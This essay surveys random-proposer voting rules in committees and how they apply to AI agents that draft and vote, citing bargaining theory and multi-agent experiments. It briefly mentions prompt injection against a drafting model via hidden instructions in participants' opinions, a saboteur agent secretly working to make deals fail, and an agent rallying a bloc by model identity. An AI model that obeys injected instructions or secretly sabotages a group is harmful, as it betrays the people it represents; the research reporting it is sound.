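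A committee that divides a budget every year can set the fallback in advance, for instance at an equal split or the average of several past years, and keep it the same whatever passes. A proposer who took the whole budget this year would then not reduce the share needed to win anyone's vote next year. The committee would need to agree on the fallback before drawing the proposer, since a member who already expects to write the proposal would prefer a fallback that leaves the others with little.

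## Random proposers when the choice is a policy on a scale

A proposer who divides money can pay for some members' votes and leave the others out. This does not work when a committee sets a tax rate or a speed limit, because every member lives under the same policy. To win Bob's vote, Alice has to move the policy towards what he wants, and the new policy applies to Carol too.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol set a tax rate, measured in points above or below Bob's favourite rate. Carol's favourite is −3, Bob's is 0 and Alice's is 3. Their preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning each member has one favourite and likes a rate less the farther it is from that favourite on either side. Bob and Carol both prefer 0 to any higher rate, and Bob and Alice both prefer it to any lower one. So 0, the favourite of the median member, Bob, is a Condorcet winner. The same reasoning applies to any committee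 with an odd number of members.

A Condorcet winner can pass only if someone proposes it. Suppose the current rate is 3 and the committee draws one member at random to make a single proposal. Alice would keep the rate at 3, and Bob would move it to 0. Carol could move it to −3, because Bob likes −3 as much as 3 and we assume he votes yes when he is indifferent. The draw gives each member an equal chance to propose, but the rate may end up at either extreme.

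### Why a second draw helps

In *Voting with Random Proposers*, Gersbach and Valkanova (2025) suggest repeating the draw for a number of rounds that everyone knows in advance. In each round, a randomly drawn member proposes a policy, and everyone votes between it and the previous round's winner. Only the last winner takes effect. When members divide money, carrying the winner forward like this can give the last proposer everything, but when they choose a policy on a scale, the last proposer can't pass anything farther from Bob's favourite than the previous round's winner.

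Suppose there are two rounds, and a member's loss is the squared distance between the final rate and their favourite. Alice wins the first draw and passes a rate *x* between 0 and 3. The final rate then depends on who wins the second draw.

| Second proposer | Final rate | Alice's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | *x* | (3 − *x*)² |
| Bob | 0 | 9 |
| Carol | −*x* | (3 + *x*)² |

Each row has a one-third chance, so Alice's expected loss is

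9 + (2/3)*x*².

This is smallest when *x* is 0, so Alice proposes Bob's favourite. A rate of 1 would reduce her loss from 9 to 4 if she won the second draw, but raise it to 16 if Carol won it and passed −1. Carol has the same reason to propose 0 if she goes first, and Bob wants 0. The rate is therefore 0 after the first round, and the last proposer cannot change it.

Alice proposes 0 because Carol might be next. She would still propose 0 if she knew that Carol would be next, but she would keep the rate at 3 if she knew that she would make both proposals. Knowing who is next therefore helps a proposer here only if that person is an ally, whereas in the division of a dollar it helps no matter who is next. With three members taking turns, nobody follows an ally, so two rounds in a fixed order also lead to 0. The order matters more in a larger committee, where the rate can stay at 3 if two members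 who both want 3 have the last two turns.

The result also depends on losses growing faster than the distance from a person's favourite. If Alice's loss equalled that distance, her three possible losses would be 3 − *x*, 3 and 3 + *x*. These average 3 for every *x*, so she would have no reason to prefer 0. If losses grew more slowly than distance, she would prefer to leave the rate at 3 and hope to win again.

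### When extreme members prefer to gamble

Even with quadratic losses, Alice may gamble if the members' favourites are lopsided. Suppose Carol's favourite is −1 instead of −3, and the current rate is 3. If Alice leaves it there, the final rate will be 3, 0 or −1, with losses to her of 0, 9 or 16. Her average loss is about 8.3, which is better than the certain loss of 9 from proposing 0. She can accept the risk because Carol's favourite is now closer to hers. If it were below about −1.24, Alice would propose 0 again.

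The current rate also matters. If it were 1, Alice could not pass anything farther than 1 from Bob's favourite. Carol could then match any move Alice made, as in the first example, and Alice would propose 0.

Gersbach and Valkanova generalise this comparison to a very large society with favourites spread over a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone knows the distribution of favourites, and losses are quadratic. Let *m* be the median favourite, *μ* the mean and *σ*² the variance. Let *A*(*r*) be the share of members whose favourites lie more than *r* above the median, *B*(*r*) the share more than *r* below it, and *H* the distance from the median to the nearer end of the scale. In the version of August 2026, two rounds are enough from any starting policy and with any first proposer if three conditions hold:

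- The integral of *A*(*r*) − *B*(*r*) from 0 to *H* is at least zero if *m* is at most 1/2, and at most zero otherwise.
- For every distance *h* up to *H* and every favourite *θ* on the scale, the integral of *r*[*A*(*r*) + *B*(*r*)] from 0 to *h* is at least (*θ* − *m*) times the integral of *A*(*r*) − *B*(*r*) over the same range.
- *σ*² ≥ *m*² − *μ*² if *m* is at least 1/2, and *σ*² ≥ (1 − *m*)² − (1 − *μ*)² otherwise.

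The first condition limits how lopsided the distribution can be near the median. The second ensures that no member would rather pass a policy somewhat to one side of the median. The third concerns the most extreme member. If the median is above 1/2, this member is at 0 and loses *m*² if the median's favourite wins. By passing 0 in the first round, this member would let the last proposer choose any policy on the scale, with an average loss of *σ*² + *μ*². The condition requires this average loss to be at least *m*², so that the member does not gain by passing 0. With a median of 0.7 and a mean of 0.65, for example, the standard deviation must be at least 0.26.

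If the third condition fails, members beyond a certain threshold will gamble, but only if the current policy is beyond it too. The second condition then has to hold only for members who are not beyond the threshold. Two rounds are still enough if either the starting policy or the first proposer is less extreme than the threshold. Suppose the share of members with favourites below any point *v* is *v*³, which puts the median at 0.79. The gamblers are then the members with favourites below about 0.35, who make up 4 percent of the society. If the starting policy is also below that point, the procedure reaches the median's favourite with a probability of about 96 percent in two rounds and 99.8 percent in three.

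More rounds make the median's favourite more likely to win, because it loses only if every proposer before the last is a gambler. Gamblers are all on one side of the median, so they make up at most half of the members. With six rounds, the chance of drawing five gamblers in a row is at most 1 in 32, so the median's favourite wins at least 96.8 percent of the time.

Gersbach and Valkanova show that the same policy wins each round whether members look ahead or just vote for the option they like better. Their model assumes that members know where the median lies, but members of a real committee may not. A proposal would then reveal something about the proposer's views and perhaps about everyone else's. Gersbach and Valkanova expect proposers to remain moderate in that case, but they have not proved it, and the committee might need more rounds.

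### Giving up a vote to propose

Members can also choose whether to propose, if they must give something up to do so. In *Propose or Vote*, Gersbach (2025) lets each member either apply to make a proposal or keep the right to vote. If only one member applies, that member's proposal takes effect automatically. If several apply, the committee draws two of their proposals at random, and the members who did not apply vote between them. A coin toss settles ties. If nobody applies, a randomly chosen member's favourite policy takes effect.

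The committee with favourites at −3, 0 and 3 has an equilibrium in which only Bob applies, and his favourite takes effect without a vote. If Alice applied too, Carol would be the only voter and would choose 0 over any positive rate. If Alice were the only applicant, Bob would gain by applying, because Carol would vote for his proposal. Gersbach proves that such an equilibrium exists for any odd number of members with different favourites. He also rules out every other equilibrium with one or two applicants, but needs further conditions to rule out those with more.

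Committees with an even number of members can have a more extreme outcome. Suppose four members have favourite policies at −4, −3, 3 and 4. In one equilibrium, the two moderates apply and a coin toss decides between −3 and 3. In another, the two extreme members apply, the moderates split their votes, and the result is −4 or 4.

Neither extreme member gains by acting differently. The member at −4 has an even chance of losing 0 or 64, so he loses 32 on average. If he kept his vote instead, the other extreme proposal would take effect and he would lose 64. To win the vote of the member at 3, he would have to propose at least 2, and he would then lose at least 36.

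The moderates cannot do better by acting alone either. The member at −3 loses 25 on average. If she applied too, the only remaining voter would be the member at 3, who would choose 4 over −4 or −3. The proposal of 4 would then win whenever it was one of the two drawn, which happens two thirds of the time, so the member at −3 would lose at least 32.7 on average. She could beat 4 only by proposing more than 2, and then she would lose more than 33 on average.

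All four members would be better off in the equilibrium where the moderates apply. Average losses there are 25 for the extreme members and 18 for the moderates, compared with 32 and 25 in the other equilibrium. The rule that applicants lose their votes discourages extreme members from joining two moderate applicants, but it also keeps the moderates from challenging two extreme applicants.

Gersbach's remedy is to run a knockout among all the proposals, instead of drawing only two, and to add an artificial voter when the number of members is even. He calls this an "AI voter", but it could be any machine that votes according to a randomly drawn favourite. He proves that these rules have only one equilibrium, in which only the median member applies. However, the machine never proposes, so the proof does not cover cases where the machine is the median. In the four-member example, that happens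 whenever its favourite falls between −3 and 3. If its favourite is above 3, the median member is the one at 3, so the machine's random position determines which side wins.

### Patient bargaining and permanent proposers

Banks and Duggan (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Collective Choice*, extend the Baron–Ferejohn model to policies on a single scale. They find that here, too, stationary equilibrium outcomes approach the median member's favourite policy as members become more patient.

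The three-member example shows how this happens. Suppose the rate stays at 3 until a proposal passes, and Alice and Carol offer Bob rates at a distance *x* from his favourite, on opposite sides. If Bob votes no, he has the old rate for one more round, which has a weight of 1 − δ in his calculation. The next proposer then has a two-thirds chance of being Alice or Carol. Bob therefore accepts as long as

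*x*² ≤ 9(1 − δ) + (2/3)δ*x*².

The table gives the largest *x* that he accepts.

| δ | Farthest rate from 0 that can pass, random proposer | Same, if Alice always proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

If Alice always proposes, patience does not help Bob, because rejecting her offer only leads to the same offer again. In *A Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making*, Banks and Duggan (2003) find more generally that adding unlimited rounds does not change Romer and Rosenthal's result when losses are quadratic. The prospect of a different proposer moves the policy towards the median.

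A fixed rotation works at least as well in this example. If Alice, Carol and Bob take turns in that order and δ is 0.9, Alice can pass a rate of 1.3 and Carol one of about −0.9, both closer to 0 than under the lottery. Alice and Carol want to move the rate in opposite directions, so both need Bob's vote, and his own turn is never far away. Knowing the order therefore does not let them win his vote with a small concession, whereas it would in the division of a dollar.

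The result for random proposers also depends less on stationarity than the corresponding result for dividing money. Cho and Duggan (2007), in *Bargaining Foundations of the Median Voter Theorem*, let members respond to anything that has happened before. They prove that the proposals that can pass still approach the median's favourite in every subgame perfect equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Delay is still possible, but it hardly affects patient members.

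Cho and Duggan's proof covers recognition rules in which each member's chance of proposing depends on past events, as long as that chance never falls below some positive minimum. The proof therefore does not cover a fixed rotation, in which most members have no chance of proposing in a given round. A chair could favour allies in the draw without changing the long-run result for very patient members, but could not exclude anyone.

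In their study of chairs and party leaders who control the agenda, Ali and colleagues consider a permanent proposer who can revise the policy several times before a deadline. The extra rounds do not help her when the policy is a point on a scale. If she wants 3 and the rate is already between 0 and 3, any change she would like makes the median member and everyone below him worse off, so the rate stays where it is. Her power still depends on the starting policy, an advantage that two random proposers can remove.

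### Policies with several dimensions

When policies lie on a scale, every majority includes the median member or someone who agrees with him about which way to move policy. When policies differ in more than one way, majorities can form around different combinations of issues, and a permanent proposer can play them off against each other. Ali and colleagues illustrate this with four policies, W, X, Y and Z, and a chair who proposes but doesn't vote. The following preferences, from best to worst, fit their example.

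| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | W | X | Y | Z |
| Alice | Z | W | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z | W |
| Carol | Y | Z | W | X |

The current policy is Z, and the chair has three rounds. In the last round, she can replace Z with Y, Y with X, or X with W, because a majority prefers each of these changes. The members work backward from this. If Z is still in place in the second round, approving Y will lead to X in the last round, while rejecting it will lead to Y. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, so the proposal would pass.

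In the first round, approving Y will therefore lead to W, while rejecting it will lead to X. Alice and Carol prefer W to X, so they approve Y, and the committee ends up with W. All three members would rather have kept Z. They vote this way because the chair can choose her next proposal after seeing each vote, and Z will be replaced however they vote.

Ali and colleagues call a problem *manipulable* if, for every policy other than the chair's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority strictly prefer. They prove that a chair who makes every proposal and has enough rounds gets her favourite policy, or very nearly, from any starting point if and only if the problem is manipulable. When members judge policies by their distance from their own favourites, almost every problem with three or more dimensions is manipulable, even if the members nearly agree with each other and the chair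 wants something very different. In two dimensions, the problem is not manipulable if the chair's favourite lies outside the area enclosed by the members' favourites.

A chair can therefore gain by bundling issues. If the median member blocks her preferred tax rate, she can combine it with two other questions, even ones the committee has already settled to her liking. Any problem also becomes manipulable when the proposer can transfer benefits between members. In problems of dividing benefits, three rounds are enough under any quota of up to two thirds.

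A deadline helps the chair too. If the committee in the example could keep revising the policy until she chose to stop, she could get no further than Y. Bob and Carol would refuse to replace Y with X, because they would expect her to replace X with W, which both like less than Y. With a known last round, she can get X because the rules prevent her from then moving to W. Ali and colleagues conclude that a chair may benefit from inventing a deadline.

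Drawing proposers at random ends the chair's monopoly on proposals, but it does not restore the guarantees that hold when policies lie on a single scale. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol live in three towns at the corners of a triangle with sides of 10 kilometres, and each wants a new hospital as close as possible. The centre of the triangle is 5.8 kilometres from every town, but Alice and Bob both prefer the point halfway between their towns, which is 5 kilometres from each. Alice and Carol would then prefer a site nearer to both of them. Whatever the site, some pair always prefers another, so no location is a Condorcet winner.

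Even if the first proposer puts the hospital at the centre, the last one can propose moving it. As the last proposer, Alice could offer Bob a site on the line between their towns, just under 5.8 kilometres from his and about 4.2 from her own. Carol would be 8.7 kilometres away. If each member has an equal chance of making this last proposal and chooses a partner at random, each can expect a distance of about 6.2 kilometres, which is farther than if the hospital stayed at the centre.

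The two-round guarantee of Gersbach and Valkanova therefore does not apply, because the next proposer could defeat any proposal with another. They suggest that random proposers might still resolve majority cycles probabilistically, but leave the members' incentives in that setting for future research. Gersbach's *Propose or Vote* has the same limit because it also relies on a Condorcet winner. Banks and Duggan's bargaining model still has stationary equilibria in several dimensions, but under majority rule there is almost never a single stable policy for patient members' proposals to approach. Cho and Duggan's stronger result covers only one dimension.

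A committee can avoid some of this by deciding each dimension separately, which also prevents a chair from bundling issues. Each decision is a choice on a scale with its own median, as long as members' views on one question do not depend on the answer to another. But the result depends on how the committee divides the question. Suppose Bob's and Carol's towns lie on an east–west line, with Alice's to the north. If the committee decides the north–south and east–west positions separately and each decision reaches its median, the hospital will be halfway between Bob and Carol. If it instead decides the position along the line between Alice and Bob and the distance from that line, the hospital will be halfway between those two. The member who defines the questions can therefore choose which town will be farthest from the hospital, even if everyone has an equal chance of proposing the answers.

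## AI agents as proposers

AI systems already act as proposers in two kinds of setting. In one, a language model drafts a text and people vote on it. In the other, several AI agents, each acting for a person or a group, write proposals and vote on them. Choosing the drafter by lottery can only matter if more than one participant could write the text, and in the first setting the model is often the only one that could.

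### One model that drafts for many people

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help people who disagree find common ground. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes a set of possible group statements, for example 32 of them.
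3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the statements.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the leading statements.
5. The participants rank these themselves and write critiques of the winner.
6. The models use the critiques to produce revised statements. The participants rank these too, and then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

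In the experiment, this took about 15 minutes per question. Participants endorsed the resulting statements more than those written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers also tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most.

The participants supply opinions and critiques, but the same model writes every text they vote on, so it is a permanent proposer and no participant can be drawn as drafter. The theory's worst case does not apply, because the model has no share of a dollar to keep and offers several statements instead of one. Whoever trains the model and picks the voting rule still has some power over the result. Tessler and colleagues point out that a different rule could deliberately give minorities more weight. The version in the experiment gave minority views proportional weight at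 first, but more than that after the critiques.

A participant might also try to influence the drafting model directly by hiding instructions for it in a written opinion. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* examines how the success of such attacks depends on the balance of opinion in the group and on the attacker's rhetoric. Drawing lots among the participants would not prevent these attacks, because the model writes the draft whoever wins the draw.

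Another design lets everyone draft proposals. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where each user's AI agent writes an opinion for them. Any agent may add a candidate statement if an important position seems to be missing, and every agent ranks all the candidates. The platform applies the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs and selects the Condorcet winner if there is one. No drafter can keep a rival text off the ballot, so it matters less who writes first.

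Low and colleagues compared the platform's winning statements with those from nine other methods in ten deliberations. Two language models judged which statement represented each agent better. Counting only clear verdicts, the platform's statement beat one written by a single model in 62 percent of cases according to one judge and 93 percent according to the other. When the agents only ranked 15 candidates written by a single model, the winner beat the same single-model statement in 24 and 36 percent of cases. These results favour shared drafting, but the platform's agents also had weeks to add and rank statements, while the other methods had one round.

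### Three agents and a single offer

Fuad Ali's experiments concern the second setting, where AI agents both propose and vote. In the first study, three copies of GPT-4.1 each represented a different group, with instructions to earn as much as possible for it. The first representative made an opening offer, the other two answered with counteroffers, and the first then settled on a final offer. If the final offer failed, each group received its fallback. In 12 of the games, the groups' interests conflicted, and only one of eight plans would have left all three better off. Each of these games ran twice under each voting rule, once with messages accompanying the counteroffers and once without.

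| Result in conflict games | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, at one group's expense | 15 | 0 |
| Passed, with a gain for every group | 0 | 2 |
| Failed | 9 | 22 |

Unanimity protected every group from a loss but usually left them all with the fallback. This happened because the one plan that would have benefited everyone rarely reached a final vote, not because voters were stubborn. It did so only twice under unanimity, and the other two representatives never suggested it in their 24 counteroffers.

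Ali then replayed these games up to the final offer and gave some proposers an aid that listed how many groups would gain from each plan, repeated the number of votes needed, and included an instruction to assume that groups vote for gains and against losses. Under unanimity, the number of proposers who offered the compromise rose from one to nine out of 12. The proposers had therefore missed offers that would have benefited their own groups.

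The main experiment used a different model, Qwen3-Next-80B, in 60 simpler games under unanimity. One of them had these payoffs:

| Plan | Proposer | Party at risk | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer's favourite | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Compromise A | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Compromise B | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

Before the offer, the party that would lose from the proposer's favourite plan could publicly request a different plan. In all 60 games it asked for the compromise that suited it best. Two copies of the proposer then each made an offer. Both saw the payoffs, the request and a reminder that all three votes were needed, but only one saw how many groups would gain from each plan.

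The share of games that ended in a deal benefiting everyone rose from 6 of 60 without the counts to 31 of 60 with them, an increase of 42 percentage points (95 percent interval, 19 to 59). Every offer that helped all three groups passed, and the party at risk voted against all 83 offers that would have hurt it. In the game above, both copies offered the plan that pays 77, 33 and 71, and all three groups ended up with their fallback. The party at risk had a veto and had named a better plan, but only the proposer could put that plan to a vote.

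The counts did not make the proposer especially good at choosing plans that benefited everyone. Two of the four plans did, so choosing at random would have put one of them to the vote in about 30 of the 60 games. Always voting on the requested plan would have put one to the vote in all 60.

Ali did not vary who proposed, but the payoffs in the example suggest what would happen if an equal lottery chose who made the single offer. If each party offered the plan with the highest payoff for itself, two of the three would offer the plan that hurts the party at risk. Under unanimity, the groups would then reach a deal only when that party won the draw, one time in three. If each party instead offered its best plan among those that could pass, every draw would lead to a compromise.

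Under majority rule, the proposer's favourite plan would pass. The party at risk would get 33 with a fixed proposer and about 41 on average with a proposer chosen by lottery, slightly less than its fallback of 42. The lottery would give it a chance to propose its own plan, while a veto would guarantee it 42.

### Whether it helps to go first

In *AI Tour Meeting*, Kikuta (2026) had three agents with different tastes plan a day trip. They took turns in a fixed order, and an agent could search the web or question the others before proposing an itinerary. A proposal accepted by a majority replaced the current itinerary, and the meeting ended when all three agents said in succession that they were satisfied. Kikuta set up 50 meetings at each of three levels of conflict and ran each meeting three times, so that every agent had each place in the order once.

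The order of proposing made no significant difference when the agents wanted similar things. When their preferences conflicted, the others accepted significantly more proposals from the second and third seats than from the first. Kikuta suggests that later agents could learn from earlier proposals and votes. In support of this, most of the successful proposals from the first seat came after that agent had asked the others what they wanted. It is unclear from the results whether later proposers also got better trips for themselves, because an agent may win votes by giving more away.

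*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) found an advantage to speaking first in debates among AI models. Two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model debated multiple-choice questions for four rounds, then settled each question by a majority of their final answers. The analysis covers questions on which the two sides disagreed beforehand and the group adopted one side's answer. The stronger model's answer prevailed 80 percent of the time when that model spoke first and 59 percent when it spoke last. The groups were also slightly more accurate when the stronger model spoke first, at 68.8 percent compared with 66.4 percent.

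These results are compatible because speaking in a debate differs from proposing for a vote. Xu and colleagues' agents all had the same task, and none controlled what was on the ballot. The first speaker had influence because the others read its answer before giving their own. A proposer has to satisfy voters who compare the offer with what they would get by refusing, so knowing what they want helps the proposer. A committee that talks before it drafts could see both effects. To limit the first speaker's influence, it could collect everyone's position at the same time, before anyone speaks.

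Taking turns can also make agents too willing to wait. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents took turns proposing for up to 15 rounds, and a deal needed four votes. One agent secretly wanted every deal to fail. In the main set of games, agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash reached agreement in 47 percent of games, and those running Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 42 percent. Yet every game contained a deal that the four honest agents all preferred to no deal and could have passed on their own.

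Many games failed because an honest agent joined the saboteur in rejecting an acceptable offer, often hoping for a better one. One agent reasoned privately that round 8 of 15 was far too early to settle. In the theory, the prospect of another proposal restrains the current proposer because voters know what waiting is worth. Agents that overestimate the value of waiting may end up with nothing. Sarker and colleagues mainly tested whether trust scores help and kept the order of proposers the same across conditions, so their results cannot show whether another order would have worked better.

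No published experiment seems to have tested random recognition among AI agents that vote on proposals. Kikuta's software could run such an experiment, since it offers a random order of turns and an option to give everyone one turn per cycle, much like drawing without replacement. But the reported analyses use a fixed order or let each speaker choose the next.

Two related studies examine leaders rather than proposers. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the example of two players who want to go out together but prefer different entertainment. If one player always chooses, that player gains far more over time, while alternating gives the worse-off player the highest possible total. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), groups of agents with an elected leader achieved 55 percent more welfare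 on average than groups without one. The agents most often elected leaders whose profiles favoured rewarding the group, whereas a lottery would not select for such leaders.

A direct test would need at least two rounds, with a new draw after each rejection, so that voters could gain something by refusing an offer.

### Whether better drafters would take more

In laboratory groups that could not talk, human proposers gained only about half the advantage that the theory predicts. This may be partly because it is hard to work out who would vote yes for a small share, since proposers in experiments by Agranov and colleagues kept more for themselves at the university with the stronger mathematics students.

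A capable AI system could calculate exactly what waiting is worth to each voter. In the five-member committees where student proposers kept 44 percent of the money, an AI proposer might get the predicted 68 percent if voters accepted offers of that value. The lottery would still limit the proposer's share, but the committee would lose the extra protection that human caution and mistakes provide.

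However, older models did not always press their advantage. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models from the GPT-4.1 generation bargained over a price as buyers and sellers. They mostly ignored their bargaining position, conceding more when it was strong and less when it was weak. Instructions may matter as well as skill. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain buyers and sellers, cautions that the shares its agents won depend on the prompts for each role and do not by themselves measure a model's bargaining tendencies. Neither study involved a majority vote, where a proposer can leave someone out.

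Another risk is that an agent running on a weak model will vote for a bad deal. When GPT-5.4-Mini played Sarker and colleagues' games without its reasoning mode, the agents almost always reached a deal, but in about two thirds of the games an agent accepted less than it would have received without a deal. With reasoning switched on, this happened in about one game in seven. A group that gives its representative a cheaper model could lose more than it saves, even if that representative has an equal chance of drafting the proposal.

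The voting rule determines whether a proposer that calculates better harms the other groups. Ali's aid made GPT-4.1 more likely to choose the plan that gave its own group the highest payoff among those that enough groups would support. The increase was 32 percentage points, averaged over both voting rules. In the example game, a proposer that reasons this way would offer compromise B under unanimity and receive 57. Under majority rule, it would offer the plan that gives it 77, and the party at risk would lose 9 points. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and stronger ones probably don't need this aid.

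### Drawing among copies of one model

A random draw also limits proposal power less when the agents in it would write the same proposal. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody seems to have tested it. Suppose the agents in six of nine seats run the same model with the same aim. In an equal lottery, one of the six makes the first proposal two times in three. Under simple majority, they can also pass their own proposals without other votes. If δ is 0.9, the six together would expect about 95 cents of each dollar, by the same calculation as for the bloc of three in a committee of five.

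Copies of the same model can be given different aims. In Ali's games, one model filled all three seats, but each copy had instructions to serve a different group, and the party at risk never voted for an offer that would have hurt it. Choosing the proposer at random from such copies would change whose interests the proposal served, but it might do little about errors the copies share. In most games without the counts, the proposer made an offer that could not pass, and another copy in the same position would probably have done the same.

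Agents for different people can also write much the same text. In one Habermolt deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, even though almost all the users had given their agents substantial information about themselves. A random draw would have picked that opening two times in three. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar. Opinions varied more when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic. For a lottery among AI drafters, good information about each person may therefore matter more than using models from several companies.

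In some systems the rules give every possible drafter the same aim. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a legislature in which the chair of a nine-member committee decides whether to drop a bill, shrink it or expand it before it goes to the floor. The chair's payoff is the members' combined valuation of the bill, in which the chair's valuation counts no more than anyone else's, plus any contributions from interest groups. Any member who became chair would have the same payoff, so if all nine ran the same model, choosing the chair by lot should make no difference.

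Labels may also create blocs among agents. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes an excerpt from a leadership election in which an agent tried to unite the GPT agents against a coalition of Qwen agents. The agent ran on Qwen but had been told it was a Gemma model. One excerpt can't establish how common this is, but it suggests that a committee should be careful about telling agents which models the others use, even if it records the models for its own checks.

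AI agents are easy to copy, so if a lottery chooses the proposer and every agent gets one ticket, someone can improve their chances of drafting by running more agents. A committee could give one ticket to each person or organisation instead, provided it can verify who controls each agent. It would have to limit votes in the same way, because someone whose copies held a majority could otherwise reject every draft but their own.

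### Blockchains that draw a proposer

Some blockchains already choose proposers by a lottery among machines, and they have had to keep owners from gaining extra chances by running copies. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, one of which proposes the contents of each new block of transactions. Ethereum draws a proposer for every 12-second slot from its validators, computers whose owners have deposited the network's currency. A validator's chance is proportional to its deposit, up to a limit, so an owner gains nothing by splitting one deposit among several validators, but the richest owners get the most turns.

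Blockchains differ in how much notice they give of who will propose a block. Since an upgrade in December 2025, Ethereum has fixed its proposers at least 32 slots ahead, so everyone knows a validator's turn about 6 to 13 minutes in advance. This gives validators time to prepare and attackers time to target them. On Algorand, another blockchain, each participant privately runs a cryptographic lottery and publishes the proof of winning together with the proposed block, so no one else knows the result beforehand.

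When a group divides a dollar by majority rule, announcing the next proposer before the vote lets the current one take everything. That result does not carry over to Ethereum, because validators check whether a block follows the rules instead of bargaining over their votes. The next slot also goes to its chosen proposer whether or not they approve the current block. Proposers can still profit by choosing which transactions to include and in what order, but this money comes mainly from users. Blockchains therefore show that a public or secret draw is technically practical at scale, but not that it would restrain a proposer who needs votes.

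Some groups of AI agents use similar procedures, in which one agent leads each round and the rest vote on its answer. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example with seven agents whose answers differ in quality. If the fourth agent leads, its mediocre answer can pass with four votes even though better answers exist. If each agent accepts any answer at least as good as its own, the four best answers could all pass, and a random leader, redrawn after each rejection, would deliver the best one only a quarter of the time.

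That paper's remedy is to evaluate all the answers at once. This works well when the agents are looking for the best answer to a question and can recognise it. When they are dividing money, for any proposed division a majority prefers some other one, so voting on all the proposals would not by itself settle which should win.
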